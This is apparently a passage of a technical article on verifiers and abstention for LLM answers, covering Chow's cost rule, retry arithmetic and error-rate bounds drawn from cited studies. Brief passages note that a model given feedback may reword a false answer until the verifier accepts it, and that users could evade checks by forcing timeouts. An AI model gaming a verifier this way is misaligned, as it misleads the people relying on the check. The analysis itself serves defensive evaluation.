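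Another approach is to state the required confidence in the prompt. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train a model to follow such instructions, but its refusal rate hardly changed with the confidence required. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace this failure to a standard training step that divides the rewards in each group of sampled answers by their spread. If half the answers in a group are right and half are wrong, the rewards are 1 and −1 with an error penalty of 1, and 1 and −9 with a penalty of 9. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread turns both pairs into 1 and −1, so the model can't learn from them that the penalty is larger in the second case.

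He and colleagues removed the division and kept the largest penalties from dominating. When they raised the accuracy target in the prompt from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. A trained model can therefore be adjustable, but this one missed its 90% target by about nine points. An external threshold doesn't ensure a particular accuracy either, unless the operator calibrates it.

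### A selector on unfamiliar questions

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) also compared the two approaches using Qwen3-14B. They used four methods to train the model itself to abstain. Separately, they trained a selector, built from the same model, to predict whether a finished answer was right. The required confidence was 65% or 85%.

On TriviaQA, the selector released answers to 30.9% of questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. The best-scoring trained model answered 27.6% and got 22.1% of those wrong. The researchers didn't make the systems answer the same share of questions, but the selector answered more and still had a lower error rate. The selector learned from 2,000 questions, though, while the abstaining models learned from 504, and the abstaining models' results varied a lot between training runs.

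The selector did much worse on Natural Questions, a dataset not used in its training or calibration. It released answers to only 9.5% of questions, and 43% of those answers were wrong. Under the study's scoring, it would have done better by withholding everything. The automatic grading marked some correct answers wrong because their wording differed from the reference, so the true error rate is probably lower. But even after the researchers reviewed and corrected a sample of the grades, the selector wasn't clearly better than never answering. A separate selector can therefore fail on unfamiliar questions, just as a trained model can.

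### Confidence and evidence

None of the checks that Zhang and colleagues tested compares answers with any evidence. A model may give the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, such as that parental leave requires six months of service, and semantic entropy will then give the error the highest possible confidence. The models also had no documents to use. The results therefore concern confidence checks on small models, and they don't show how a verifier that checks answers against the handbook would compare with a trained model.

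The study also matched coverage by ranking the answers to the test questions themselves. An operator has to set the threshold in advance on other questions, so the system may answer more or fewer questions than planned.

A verifier that consults evidence makes different mistakes from a trained model, and can withhold a correct answer because the sources don't fully support it. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a test of the AI-written answers that Google places above its search results. Oumi, a company that builds verification models, examined 1,609 of these answers to short factual questions. About 91% were correct, but only 630 were both correct and fully supported by the passages they cited. The other 842 correct answers contained at least one unsupported claim. A verifier that required support for every claim would have withheld these 842, or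 57% of the correct answers.

Some of those rejections would have been justified. Oumi counted an answer as correct if it got the requested fact right, even if its other claims were false. The 57% is uncertain because Oumi's own model judged whether the sources supported the answers, and it saw only the cited passages, not the whole pages. Oumi's staff checked the model's judgements on only 25 correct answers. Google objects that the benchmark contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for.

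A bad source causes the opposite mistake, in which the verifier releases a false claim. Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, first published in The New York Times, describes how the journalist Thomas Germain wrote a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship and listed himself as the winner. A day later, Google's AI named him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited his victory. A verifier that read the blog post would have found the claim supported and released it. A confidence check on a model without web access might have withheld it, since nothing would have led the model to produce that name consistently.

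Checking an answer against its source helps when the source is right and the model misreads it. In one case, Google's AI linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but said there was no record of his induction. A verifier could have found his name on the page. The AI also wrote that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, although it opened in 1986. A Wikipedia page it cited gave both years. A strict verifier would have withheld the answer because of the contradiction, while one that required only some supporting text would have released it.

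*SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) describes a verifier that scores how far each retrieved passage supports or refutes an answer, then combines the scores. When it released 30% of answers, 16.4% of those lacked adequate support. Averaging the passage scores instead raised that figure to 25.9% at the same release rate. Neither method is a model trained to abstain, so these results don't show whether an external check withholds better than a trained model.

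Which system scored higher also depended on the test. On multi-step questions with deliberately altered evidence or answers, SURE-RAG scored 0.90 and GPT-4o, used as a judge, scored 0.73. On a separate benchmark of AI-written errors, SURE-RAG's F1 score for catching bad answers was 0.33, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4o.

### What each approach assures

The table compares four kinds of assurance. They can overlap because an operator can calibrate the score of an evidence verifier or a confidence check.

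| | What it assures | Condition | Adjustable? | If the answering model changes | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | An approved claim follows from the rules | The rules and the translation are correct | Partly, by requiring more translations to agree | Proofs remain valid, but coverage may change | The translation and the rules used |
| Calibrated | An error rate stays within a limit, on average or with stated confidence | New answers resemble the calibration set | Yes, by recalculating the threshold | Needs new calibration | Score, threshold and calibration data |
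| Measured external | Only the error rates found in a test | New answers resemble the test | Yes, if it gives a score | Needs a new test | Verdict, and any evidence consulted |
| Learned | Only the error rates found in a test | New questions resemble the test | Usually by retraining, sometimes by prompt | The new model needs its own training and test | A refusal, sometimes with a reason |

Changing the answering model affects a logical verifier least, because the verifier's rules and solver don't depend on which model wrote the answer. But the new model may phrase its answers in ways that are harder to translate, so the verifier may withhold more of them.

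A judge that has only a measured error rate can become less reliable when the model it checks improves, even if the judge itself stays the same. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that wrote answers with 15 that judged them. The judges caught fewer errors when a stronger model had written the answer. Weak models often contradict themselves, which helps a judge spot their errors, and stronger models do this less. A company that upgrades its chatbot may therefore have fewer errors overall, but its judge may miss a larger share of those that remain.

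Records are useful only if they capture the actual reason for a decision. In Pavlíček and colleagues' fact-checker, "not enough information" could come from the judge or from an overriding rule, and both happened with all ten judges they tried. A trained model's refusal is even harder to audit. The model may write that the documents don't cover the question, but that may not be why it refused.

### The case for learned abstention

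A trained model can abstain without a second step, so abstaining adds no delay. The ARc verifier takes 5 to 15 seconds per check, and semantic entropy requires generating ten more answers. Some checks are much faster, and a probe adds hardly any computation, but if a check needs a finished draft, the user can't read the answer as the model writes it.

Learned abstention also works when there are no documents to check an answer against, as may happen when someone asks a general chatbot for an obscure footballer's birthday. A confidence check would work here too, but an evidence verifier could only withhold the answer.

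The strongest argument for a trained model is that it can request missing information. Liang and colleagues trained Abstain-R1 to explain why it can't answer. If an employee hasn't stated her hours, a model that detects the gap can request them before it drafts a reply. A confidence check returns only a low score. A logical verifier can identify the missing fact, but only if someone has written a rule that uses it.

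Models can also learn to use retrieved documents to decide whether to abstain. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to assess whether the retrieved evidence is sufficient, extract the relevant parts, and then either answer or abstain.

Without such training, supplying documents can make a model abstain less or more. In Joren and colleagues' tests, retrieval cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstentions from 84% of questions to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 19%. Part of that drop is desirable, because the documents made more questions answerable. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) gave 27 models 700 answerable questions about the video game Minecraft and 300 unanswerable ones about features added after the date of the documents supplied. On the unanswerable questions, a single search raised the abstention rate in 38 of 40 configurations. Letting the models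 request further searches lowered the rate below its single-search level in 30 of the 40.

### Combining the two

An external check can catch errors that a trained model makes while appearing cautious. Thakur and colleagues asked Qwen3 32B how much protection copper horse armour gives. The supplied pages were older than the item, and the model replied that it "is not a recognized item in the game" and would give 0 armour points. The armour actually gives 4. A strict verifier with the same pages would have withheld the reply, because the pages supported neither claim.

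A check for sufficient evidence can also complement a model's own confidence. When Joren and colleagues added such a check to Gemini's confidence, the accuracy of its released answers on one set of multi-step questions rose by over 5 percentage points when it answered about 70% of them. They also trained models on examples in which the answer was "I don't know". Those models often gave more correct answers, but they still answered wrongly more often than they abstained.

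An external check that runs after a trained model can withhold more answers, but it can't restore any that the model has already declined to write. So a more lenient check can't help a model that abstains too readily, like the R-Tuned one that declined 91% of mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues tried the combination by putting a probe after a TruthRL model. At low coverage, the pair sometimes had a lower risk than TAPS, but near TruthRL's own coverage, TAPS did better on two of three datasets.

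A sensible approach is to train the model to ask for facts that only the user knows, but otherwise to let it draft an answer and have the verifier decide whether the evidence is good enough to release it. The operator can then adjust the share of questions answered without retraining the model.

How much a model's own abstentions add depends on whether it and the verifier miss the same errors. Of the 1,000 invented drafts in the first section, 900 are good and 100 are bad. The verifier alone released 855 good and 20 bad answers, a risk of 2.3%. If the model first declines half of the questions it would get wrong and 5% of those it would get right, 855 good and 50 bad drafts remain for the verifier to check.

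If the verifier still catches 80% of the bad drafts, it releases ten of them along with about 812 good ones. Risk falls to 1.2%, and coverage falls from 87.5% to about 82%. But if the 20 errors that the verifier misses are all ones that the model also does not abstain on, the system still releases all 20. Risk then stays at about 2.4%, and the model's abstentions only reduce coverage. Before relying on both, a company should therefore test the verifier on the errors that remain after the model has abstained.

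## What should happen after a rejection?

After a verifier rejects an answer, the system can withhold it, change it, ask the user a question, or hand the case to a person. The best choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and how much the user would lose by getting no answer. Chow worked out the simplest version of this choice for his numeral-reading machines.

### Chow's cost rule

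Suppose a wrong answer costs *E*, a withheld answer costs *W* and a correct answer costs nothing. If an answer has probability *p* of being wrong, releasing it costs *pE* on average, while withholding it costs *W*. Releasing is cheaper when *pE* < *W*, so the system should answer only if

*p* < *W* / *E*

This ratio is the threshold *t* in Chow's 1970 paper. The penalties below are invented. Someone who gets no answer from a trivia assistant loses a little fun. A nurse who gets no answer from a drug-dosage assistant has to look up the dose, but a wrong dose could kill a patient.

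| Assistant | Cost of withholding | Cost of a wrong answer | Answer if the chance of error is below |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trivia | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Drug dosage | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The verifier in the first section approved 875 answers, of which 2.3% were wrong, and rejected 125, of which 64% were wrong. The trivia assistant should release the approved answers and withhold the rejected ones. The dosage assistant should withhold even the approved answers, because their 2.3% error rate is far above its 0.1% threshold. If a wrong trivia answer were only 1.25 times as bad as no answer, the threshold would be 80%, and the trivia assistant should release even the rejected answers. So this verifier is worth running only if the threshold is between 2.3% and 64%.

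The penalty for withholding an answer has to be smaller than the penalty for giving a wrong one, or the system should always answer. For yes-or-no questions it has to be less than half as large, as the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) points out, because a random guess is right half the time.

The survey also warns that Chow's rule is unsuitable when the confidence scores are inexact estimates, as they nearly always are with language models. An operator can instead try several thresholds on labelled answers and choose the one with the lowest total penalty. The scores don't have to be exact everywhere. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the penalty for a rejection is 0.2 times the penalty for an error. The system then only has to determine whether an answer is more than 80% likely to be right, and would give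 the answer at either 88% or 96%.

Many companies would struggle to estimate what a withheld answer costs them. They can set a maximum risk or a minimum coverage instead. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that the best policy has the same form in each case. It releases answers whose chance of error is below some threshold and withholds those above it.

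### Choosing a response

Chow's rule compares answering with a single alternative. A chatbot has several, and some cost the user much less than silence.

| Response | Insufficient evidence | Contradictory evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold everything | If the gap affects the whole answer | If trusting the wrong source could do serious harm |
| Remove the unsupported claims | If the rest makes sense without them | Seldom, because this hides the conflict |
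| Release with a warning | If an error would do little harm | If the warning sets out both sides |
| Ask the user | If only she knows the missing fact | If she has contradicted herself |
| Pass the case to a person | If no document covers the question | If someone has to decide which document applies |

Removing claims can mislead by omission, as with the earlier rule that only full-time staff qualify for leave, and in medicine this can be dangerous. Suppose a dosage assistant writes: "Take one tablet every six hours. If you have kidney disease, take no more than two a day." The verifier finds no evidence for the second sentence and removes it. The first sentence is true for most people, but a patient with kidney disease who follows it will take four tablets a day. The shortened answer could still satisfy a conformal factuality guarantee if the general instruction is labeled as true.

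The system can keep each claim together with its conditions and exceptions, so that if it can't confirm an exception, it withholds the instruction too. It should also tell the user what it removed. Otherwise, if two handbook pages disagree about how long parental leave lasts and the verifier deletes the length, the employee has no reason to ask anyone about it.

A warning is most useful when it is specific. An employee who reads "The handbook requires 12 months of service, but a memo from March requires 24" knows what to ask the personnel department. A general warning such as "This answer may contain errors" doesn't help her decide what to ask, and she will probably stop reading it if it appears under every answer.

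Passing a case to a person works especially well when documents conflict, because that person can also correct the outdated page. But it is the most expensive response, and when bad answers are rare, reviewers may spend most of their time on good ones.

### How users react to withheld answers

People may be less satisfied with a refusal than with a false answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions each, paired with correct AI answers, false ones or refusals. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then false ones, then refusals, although they recognised that the false answers were less accurate. Unexplained refusals scored about 1.2 for satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5.

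Giving a reason helped only when refusals were rare. With two refusals in 18 responses, an explanation raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. With four refusals, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. The stated reason was either insufficient or conflicting information, and participants reacted similarly to both. The distinction doesn't seem to make a refusal more welcome, but it still matters for deciding what to do next.

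This experiment probably overstates the drawbacks of withholding answers. Half of the answers were false in every group, so the system that sometimes refused was no more accurate when it did answer. Participants also never had to act on a false answer, so they were never harmed by one.

Other research suggests that false answers do more damage than users notice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the advice almost stopped saying "I don't know". They were right about a third as often as people without AI, and nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalising errors only partly reversed this. The harm from a wrong answer, *E*, should therefore include the loss of a user's justified doubt.

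Withholding some advice can also affect how people treat the rest. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight financial decisions with an AI adviser. One group learned that the AI would advise only when this was likely to help, and then received no advice on two decisions. Another group received advice every time. On the last two decisions, where everyone got advice, people who rated their own financial skills highly accepted it 53.3% of the time in the first group and 38.2% in the second. Among everyone else, acceptance was lower in the first group (68.1% versus 73.4%), but that difference could be due to chance.

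The AI's advice was always sound, and it withheld advice at random, so better advice can't explain the result. But where the first group got no advice, the comparison group got two recommendations for a particular good option, even if they had already chosen an equally good one. That may have annoyed the confident participants and made them less willing to accept later advice.

Nahar and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's confidence in a language model and their reliance on it. This helps when the answer is doubtful, but a system that hedges everything would also discourage people from using its correct answers.

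Whether withholding an answer helps also depends on what the user does next. *Learning from AVA* (2026) reports interviews about an AI assistant for policy and development research that sometimes replies "I don't know". One user said this was "half of the answer" they were looking for. Another said that if it happened too often, "I'm just going to go and use Google." Withholding an answer doesn't protect that user if Google then gives them a wrong one. Users suggested that the assistant help them refine the question or direct them to another source, and both would leave them better off after a refusal.

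### When the check itself fails

A verifier sometimes returns no verdict because it crashes, loses its connection or times out. A system that then blocks the answer fails closed, and one that releases it fails open.

Chow's rule also applies when the check fails to run. If these failures are random, an unchecked answer is as likely to be wrong as any other draft. With the first section's base rate of 10%, the trivia assistant should fail open, releasing unchecked answers, and the dosage assistant should fail closed, withholding them. Suppose the check times out on 50 of 1,000 drafts. The verifier approves 19 bad answers among the other 950. Failing open releases about five more bad answers and raises coverage from about 83% to 88%.

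Timeouts probably aren't random. Long and complicated answers take longer to check and may contain more errors. A user could also get around the verifier by asking convoluted questions until a check times out. A company that releases answers when checks don't finish should therefore measure the error rate among those answers.

Instead of blocking or releasing the answer, the system can also run the check again or show the employee the relevant handbook page without the model's summary. Either way, it should record the technical failure separately from insufficient evidence, so that staff don't look for a missing document when a server needs restarting.

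### F-DACE: protecting an "abstain" result

Even when a check works, its result can get lost if a language model writes the final message. *F-DACE* (Dey, 2026) describes a retail adviser that guards against this. Statistical programs produce three estimates of whether a discount will raise sales. F-DACE compares them and returns "recommend", "do not recommend" or "abstain". It abstains if the evidence is weak or informative estimates point in opposite directions.

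A language model chooses which analysis to run and explains the result to a manager, so it could turn an abstention into advice. In a design Dey calls fail-closed, a fixed rule checks the status of the latest analysis after the model has written its reply. If the status is "abstain", an error or "no solution", and the reply doesn't acknowledge this, the rule replaces the reply with a refusal based on the status.

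In a test of 24 questions, eight analyses ended in an abstention or an error, and all eight final replies preserved that status. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because a system that lost the status a quarter of the time would still have a 10% chance of preserving all eight. The test also evaluated the model and the rule together, so it doesn't show how much the rule contributed.

The rule can protect an abstention only if the analysis abstains first. F-DACE made a false recommendation in 31 of 180 simulations. In 30 of those 31, a hidden factor had biased all three estimates in the same way.

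Dey's test also shows that an ordinary quality score can penalize correct refusals. A language-model judge rated the replies for relevance. Those about which discounts to offer, where refusing was the right response, averaged only 0.44. When Dey told the judge to accept justified refusals, the average for all 24 replies rose from 0.80 to 1.00, although the replies hadn't changed. Tuning a chatbot on the original score would teach it to give advice it should withhold.

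### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

After a rejection, a system can have the model write a new answer instead of withholding a response, but each attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to pass the verifier.

If a model always gets a question wrong and the verifier passes 5% of wrong answers, the chance that the verifier stops all ten of ten independent attempts is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The chance that at least one wrong answer passes is therefore about 40%. To keep this chance at 5% over ten attempts, the verifier could pass only about 0.5% of wrong answers.

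Repeated attempts at a question are rarely independent, because models tend to repeat their mistakes and verifiers tend to repeat their verdicts. Suppose a verifier passes 5% of a model's wrong answers, and the model gets a question wrong on all ten attempts. If every attempt contains the same error and the verifier treats them alike, either all of them pass or none does, and the chance of a wrong answer getting through stays at 5%. Real cases fall between this and full independence. For instance, the model's errors might pass half the time on one in ten of these questions and never on the others. The average pass rate is still 5%, but ten attempts raise the chance of a wrong answer getting through to about 10%.

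Correlation also makes a retry less likely to produce a correct answer. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama 3 8B, a small model, solves problems in a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, it would have a 96% chance of solving a given problem at least once in ten tries. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

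These differences in difficulty determine whether retrying is safe. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) works out the case where every attempt has the same chances. If an attempt is correct and approved with probability *a*, and wrong and approved with probability *b*, the first approved answer is wrong with probability

*b* / (*a* + *b*)

and it takes 1/(*a* + *b*) attempts on average to get one. For the verifier in the first section, *a* is 0.855 and *b* is 0.02, so the risk is 2.3%, the same as with a single attempt. Retrying would raise coverage to almost 100% without adding any risk.

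Now suppose the model always gets the same 900 of the 1,000 questions right and the other 100 wrong. The verifier still approves 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and each new check is independent of the last.

| Attempt | Good answers approved | Bad answers approved | Wrong, of those approved on this attempt | Risk so far |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 855 | 20 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 43 | 16 | 27% | 3.9% |
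| 3 | 2 | 13 | 86% | 5.1% |
| 4 to 10 | 0 | 40 | over 99% | 9.0% |

After ten attempts, the system has released 89 of the 100 bad answers, and its risk is almost as high as it would be without a verifier. Each rejection makes it more likely that the question is one the model gets wrong. By Chow's rule, the trivia assistant should stop after two attempts, because most answers approved on the third are wrong.

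### Resampling with imperfect verifiers

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern when language models wrote programs. The verifier was the small set of tests that came with each of two programming benchmarks, and the system kept generating new programs until one passed. They used a much larger set of tests to check whether the approved program worked.

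On one of the benchmarks, the researchers gave one point for a correct program that passed, deducted points for a faulty one that passed, and gave none if nothing passed. With a four-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even though there was no deduction for extra attempts. With a high enough penalty, making no attempts was best. Programs for easy tasks usually passed within a few attempts, and programs that passed later were more often faulty.

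Unlimited attempts can't raise accuracy above the share of approved programs that are correct. For some weaker models, this limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt. Extra attempts became harmful much sooner for some models than for others. The share of faulty programs rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

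Stroebl and colleagues found that approved programs were more often faulty when a weaker model had written them. Iyengar later found that the tests accepted only 1.5% of the faulty programs by Vicuna 7B, a weak model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. Both findings can be true because the share of approved programs that are faulty depends on how many faulty programs a model writes as well as on this false acceptance rate.

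The number of attempts also affects how strict the verifier should be. When AI agents had one attempt at each of 492 software problems, filtering their fixes with a language-model verifier lowered the share solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes. With four or more attempts, a strict threshold worked better, since the agent could try again after a wrong rejection. However, Iyengar's score counts a withheld answer as no better than a wrong one, so it favours leniency more than Chow's rule would for a dosage assistant.

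A system that retries after every rejection, with no limit on attempts, stops only when an answer passes. *The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) analyses a system in which a model must get through four stages to produce a formally verified program. If each try at a stage succeeds with the same probability *δ*, the loop almost surely finishes, after an average of 4/*δ* tries, or eight when *δ* = 0.5. This is reassuring if the final check accepts only correct programs. But if the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, the same mathematics means that a question the model can never answer correctly will eventually get a wrong answer approved. The paper's 90,000 trials simulated this mathematical model, so they don't show that real success rates stay constant from one try to the next.

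### Rewriting and checking again

A system can show the model why the verifier rejected its answer, as in ARc's rewriting experiment, or have it start over. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (Rykhtik, 2026) compared the two on 72 programming tasks, allowing one retry after a rejection.

| Model | No retry | Fresh attempt | Repair with feedback |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
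| Ornith 1.5 9B | 51.4% | 59.7% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 55.6% | 62.5% | 63.9% |

None of the differences that Rykhtik tested was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't settle which method is better. The verifier's mistakes were a bigger obstacle. It accepted 69 programs by Ornith, 25 of which were wrong, and 62 by Gemma, 11 of which were wrong. Wrong first answers that passed were never retried, so even perfect retries could have raised success only to 76.4% for Ornith and 87.5% for Gemma.

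Feedback can also make false acceptance more likely. A model told which sentence failed may correct it, or may reword it until the verifier accepts it. If feedback raised the chance of a wrong answer passing from 5% to 10% per attempt, the chance of one passing within ten attempts would rise from 40% to 65%. A company should therefore measure errors in the final answers as well as in single checks.

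Checking the same answer several times is different from drawing new answers. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves that a majority vote among enough independent checks can make errors as rare as desired, provided that a single check is reliable enough. The proof doesn't cover a judge that repeats its mistakes.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates how much correlation between checks matters when a system releases an answer only if every check accepts it. In one example, half of the answers are wrong, and each check misses 30% of errors but never rejects a good answer. Five independent checks would leave 0.24% of released answers wrong. If the verdicts on a wrong answer had a correlation of 0.3, the figure would be 4.7%, about 20 times as high. Errors that pass the first few checks are the most likely to pass the next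 one, and adding more checks doesn't catch an error that the verifier always misses.

Iyengar used eight language-model judges and compared a single verdict with the majority of nine. On a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and the extra verdicts made almost no difference. On difficult science questions, the extra verdicts raised the share of questions with a correct final answer by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points. Han recommends using a different family of models or a different source of evidence instead of adding more checks of the same kind.

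## Why are rare rejections hard to evaluate?

If a verifier rejects one answer in a thousand, the model may rarely err, or the verifier may be missing almost every error, and the rejection rate alone isn't enough to tell which. People can check by labelling answers, but if bad answers are rare, they will find only a few, and their estimate of the false acceptance rate will be uncertain. With few rejections to examine, it is also hard to estimate how often the verifier is right to reject. When bad answers are rare, most rejections can be mistaken even if the verifier rejects only a few per cent of good answers.

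### No misses in 20 bad answers

Suppose a company labels 1,000 of its chatbot's answers and finds 20 bad ones, all of which the verifier rejected. The observed false acceptance rate is zero. But a verifier that accepts one bad answer in ten would have a 12% chance of rejecting all 20 (0.9²⁰).

Medical researchers have the same problem when no patient in a small study has a side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, derive the exact upper bound. If the true rate is *π*, the chance of seeing no events in *n* independent cases is (1 − *π*)ⁿ. The bound is the rate at which this chance falls to a chosen small value *α*, which here has nothing to do with false acceptance:

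(1 − *π*)ⁿ = *α*, so *π* = 1 − *α*^(1/*n*)

If a verifier misses none of 20 bad answers, the upper bound on its miss rate at 95% confidence (*α* = 0.05) is 13.9%, so it might still miss about one bad answer in seven.

The "rule of three" is a shortcut that puts the bound at about 3/*n*. It works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *π*) is close to −*π* when *π* is small. The rule gives 15% for 20 cases, which is slightly too high, and 1% for 300, which is nearly exact. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, traces the rule in the medical literature back to 1975. It also warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is, since the true rate may be far below the bound.

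For the false acceptance rate, *n* is the number of bad answers, so a strong result requires a large test set. The last column below assumes a base rate of 2%.

| Bad answers tested, none missed | Upper bound on false acceptance | Answers to label |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 13.9% | 1,000 |
| 59 | 5% | 2,950 |
| 299 | 1% | 14,950 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 149,750 |

Dividing three by all 1,000 answers instead gives 0.3%. This is a valid bound on a different quantity, the share of all answers that are both bad and released. An and colleagues' "soundness" is the same kind of measure. This share is small whenever bad answers are rare, and it would be only about 2% here even for a verifier that approved everything.

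The formula also assumes the cases are independent. If all 20 bad answers repeat one mistake about parental leave, catching them all is closer to passing one test than passing 20.

Small samples can still rule out very high rates. In Carter and Woolson's example, a cancer drug permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the rate with the treatment is below 31% at 90% confidence. But this is far from showing that the treatment is safe, and Carter and Woolson cite an earlier warning that a diagnostic test with no misses in a small sample can make people unreasonably optimistic.

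### Accuracy rewards approving everything

*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 1,161 real peer reviews of machine-learning papers. Two experts compared the reviews with the papers and found 20 that made false claims about the paper under review, a base rate of 1.7%. People wrote these reviews, but the same arithmetic applies to a chatbot's answers. The first row below shows a hypothetical detector that never flags anything. The accuracies are calculated from the published counts.

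| Detector | Bad reviews caught, of 20 | Good reviews flagged, of 1,141 | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 3 | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained for this task | 20 | 252 | 78.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 | 376 | 67.6% |

The useless detector is 20 points more accurate than the trained Qwen model, even though the Qwen model caught every bad review. A verifier that approves everything has an accuracy of 1 − *b*, where *b* is the base rate of bad answers. Another verifier is more accurate than that only if more than half of its rejections are correct. At a 2% base rate, a verifier that catches 90% of bad answers must wrongly reject fewer than about 1.8% of good ones to meet this condition.

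Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to good and bad answers, avoids this problem. By this measure, the detector that flags nothing scores 50%, Qwen 89% and Opus 92%. But the Qwen and Opus scores depend on the same 20 bad reviews. Opus missed three and Qwen none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Few rejections, or none

Opus flagged 20 reviews and was right about 17, or 85%. With so few flags, the true figure could plausibly be from 62% to 97%. A company whose verifier has rejected three answers, all correctly, has even less evidence. By the exact formula, that verifier's rejections could still be right only 37% of the time.

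If a verifier never rejects anything, there are no rejections to assess. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe such a case in *Catching One in Five*. Their company runs an agent that takes food and drink orders, and the automated gate passed all 100 conversations in a test batch. People who read the same conversations found 23 defects, including problems with cart contents and with how the agent handled order confirmations. The gate caught none of the 23, so the rule of three puts its catch rate at no more than about 13%.

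A company might hope to estimate the base rate from the rejection rate. The standard method, the Rogan–Gladen correction, adjusts for known errors. If *R* is the share of answers rejected, and *α* and *β* are again the false acceptance and false rejection rates,

*b* = (*R* − *β*) / (1 − *α* − *β*)

If a gate never rejects good answers, the base rate of bad answers is the share of all answers it rejects divided by its catch rate, which is the share of bad answers it rejects. For example, if the gate rejects 2% of all answers and catches 20% of bad ones, the base rate is 10%. If the gate rejects nothing, the formula gives a base rate of zero for any catch rate above zero, and it is undefined if the catch rate is also zero. The company then needs another way to find bad answers, such as having people read a sample.

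In this case, a language-model judge flagged a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate passed all of them because nobody had connected it to the judge's scores. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate had failed 121, all because the agent hadn't responded. Frequent rejections can therefore be as uninformative about the quality of the answers as no rejections at all.

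### Most flags can be false

Academic conferences now use automated checkers to look for references that a language model has made up. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) compared such checkers on a benchmark of 2,526 references, some valid and others with invented or altered details. In the main comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 47.6% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 5.0% of the valid ones.

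Suppose a conference receives 10,000 references, 2% of them bad. Gemini catches 95 of the 200 bad references and wrongly flags 490 of the 9,800 valid ones. Only 95 of its 585 flags are right, or about one in six. The general formula is

share of rejections that are right = *b*(1 − *α*) / [*b*(1 − *α*) + (1 − *b*)*β*]

The share of rejected references that are actually bad is usually called precision. In the benchmark comparison, where 54% of references were bad, Gemini's precision was about 92%. It falls to 16% when only 2% of references are bad, even though both error rates stay the same.

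| Checker | Bad references caught | Valid references flagged | Precision at a 2% base rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| bibtex-updater | 82.0% | 5.1% | 24.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10.4% |
| Lookup of document identifiers only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 2.6% |

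Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, so they treat its score as an upper bound. Even at that score, three out of four of its flags would be wrong.

The true base rate may well be below 2%. Kim and colleagues cite an audit that found fabricated references in 53 (1.1%) of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. A paper typically has dozens of references, so the share of bad references is probably much smaller. At a base rate of 0.5%, only 2.9% of Opus's flags would be correct. The base rate doesn't change the ranking of the checkers, which depends on the ratio of the catch rate to the false rejection rate.

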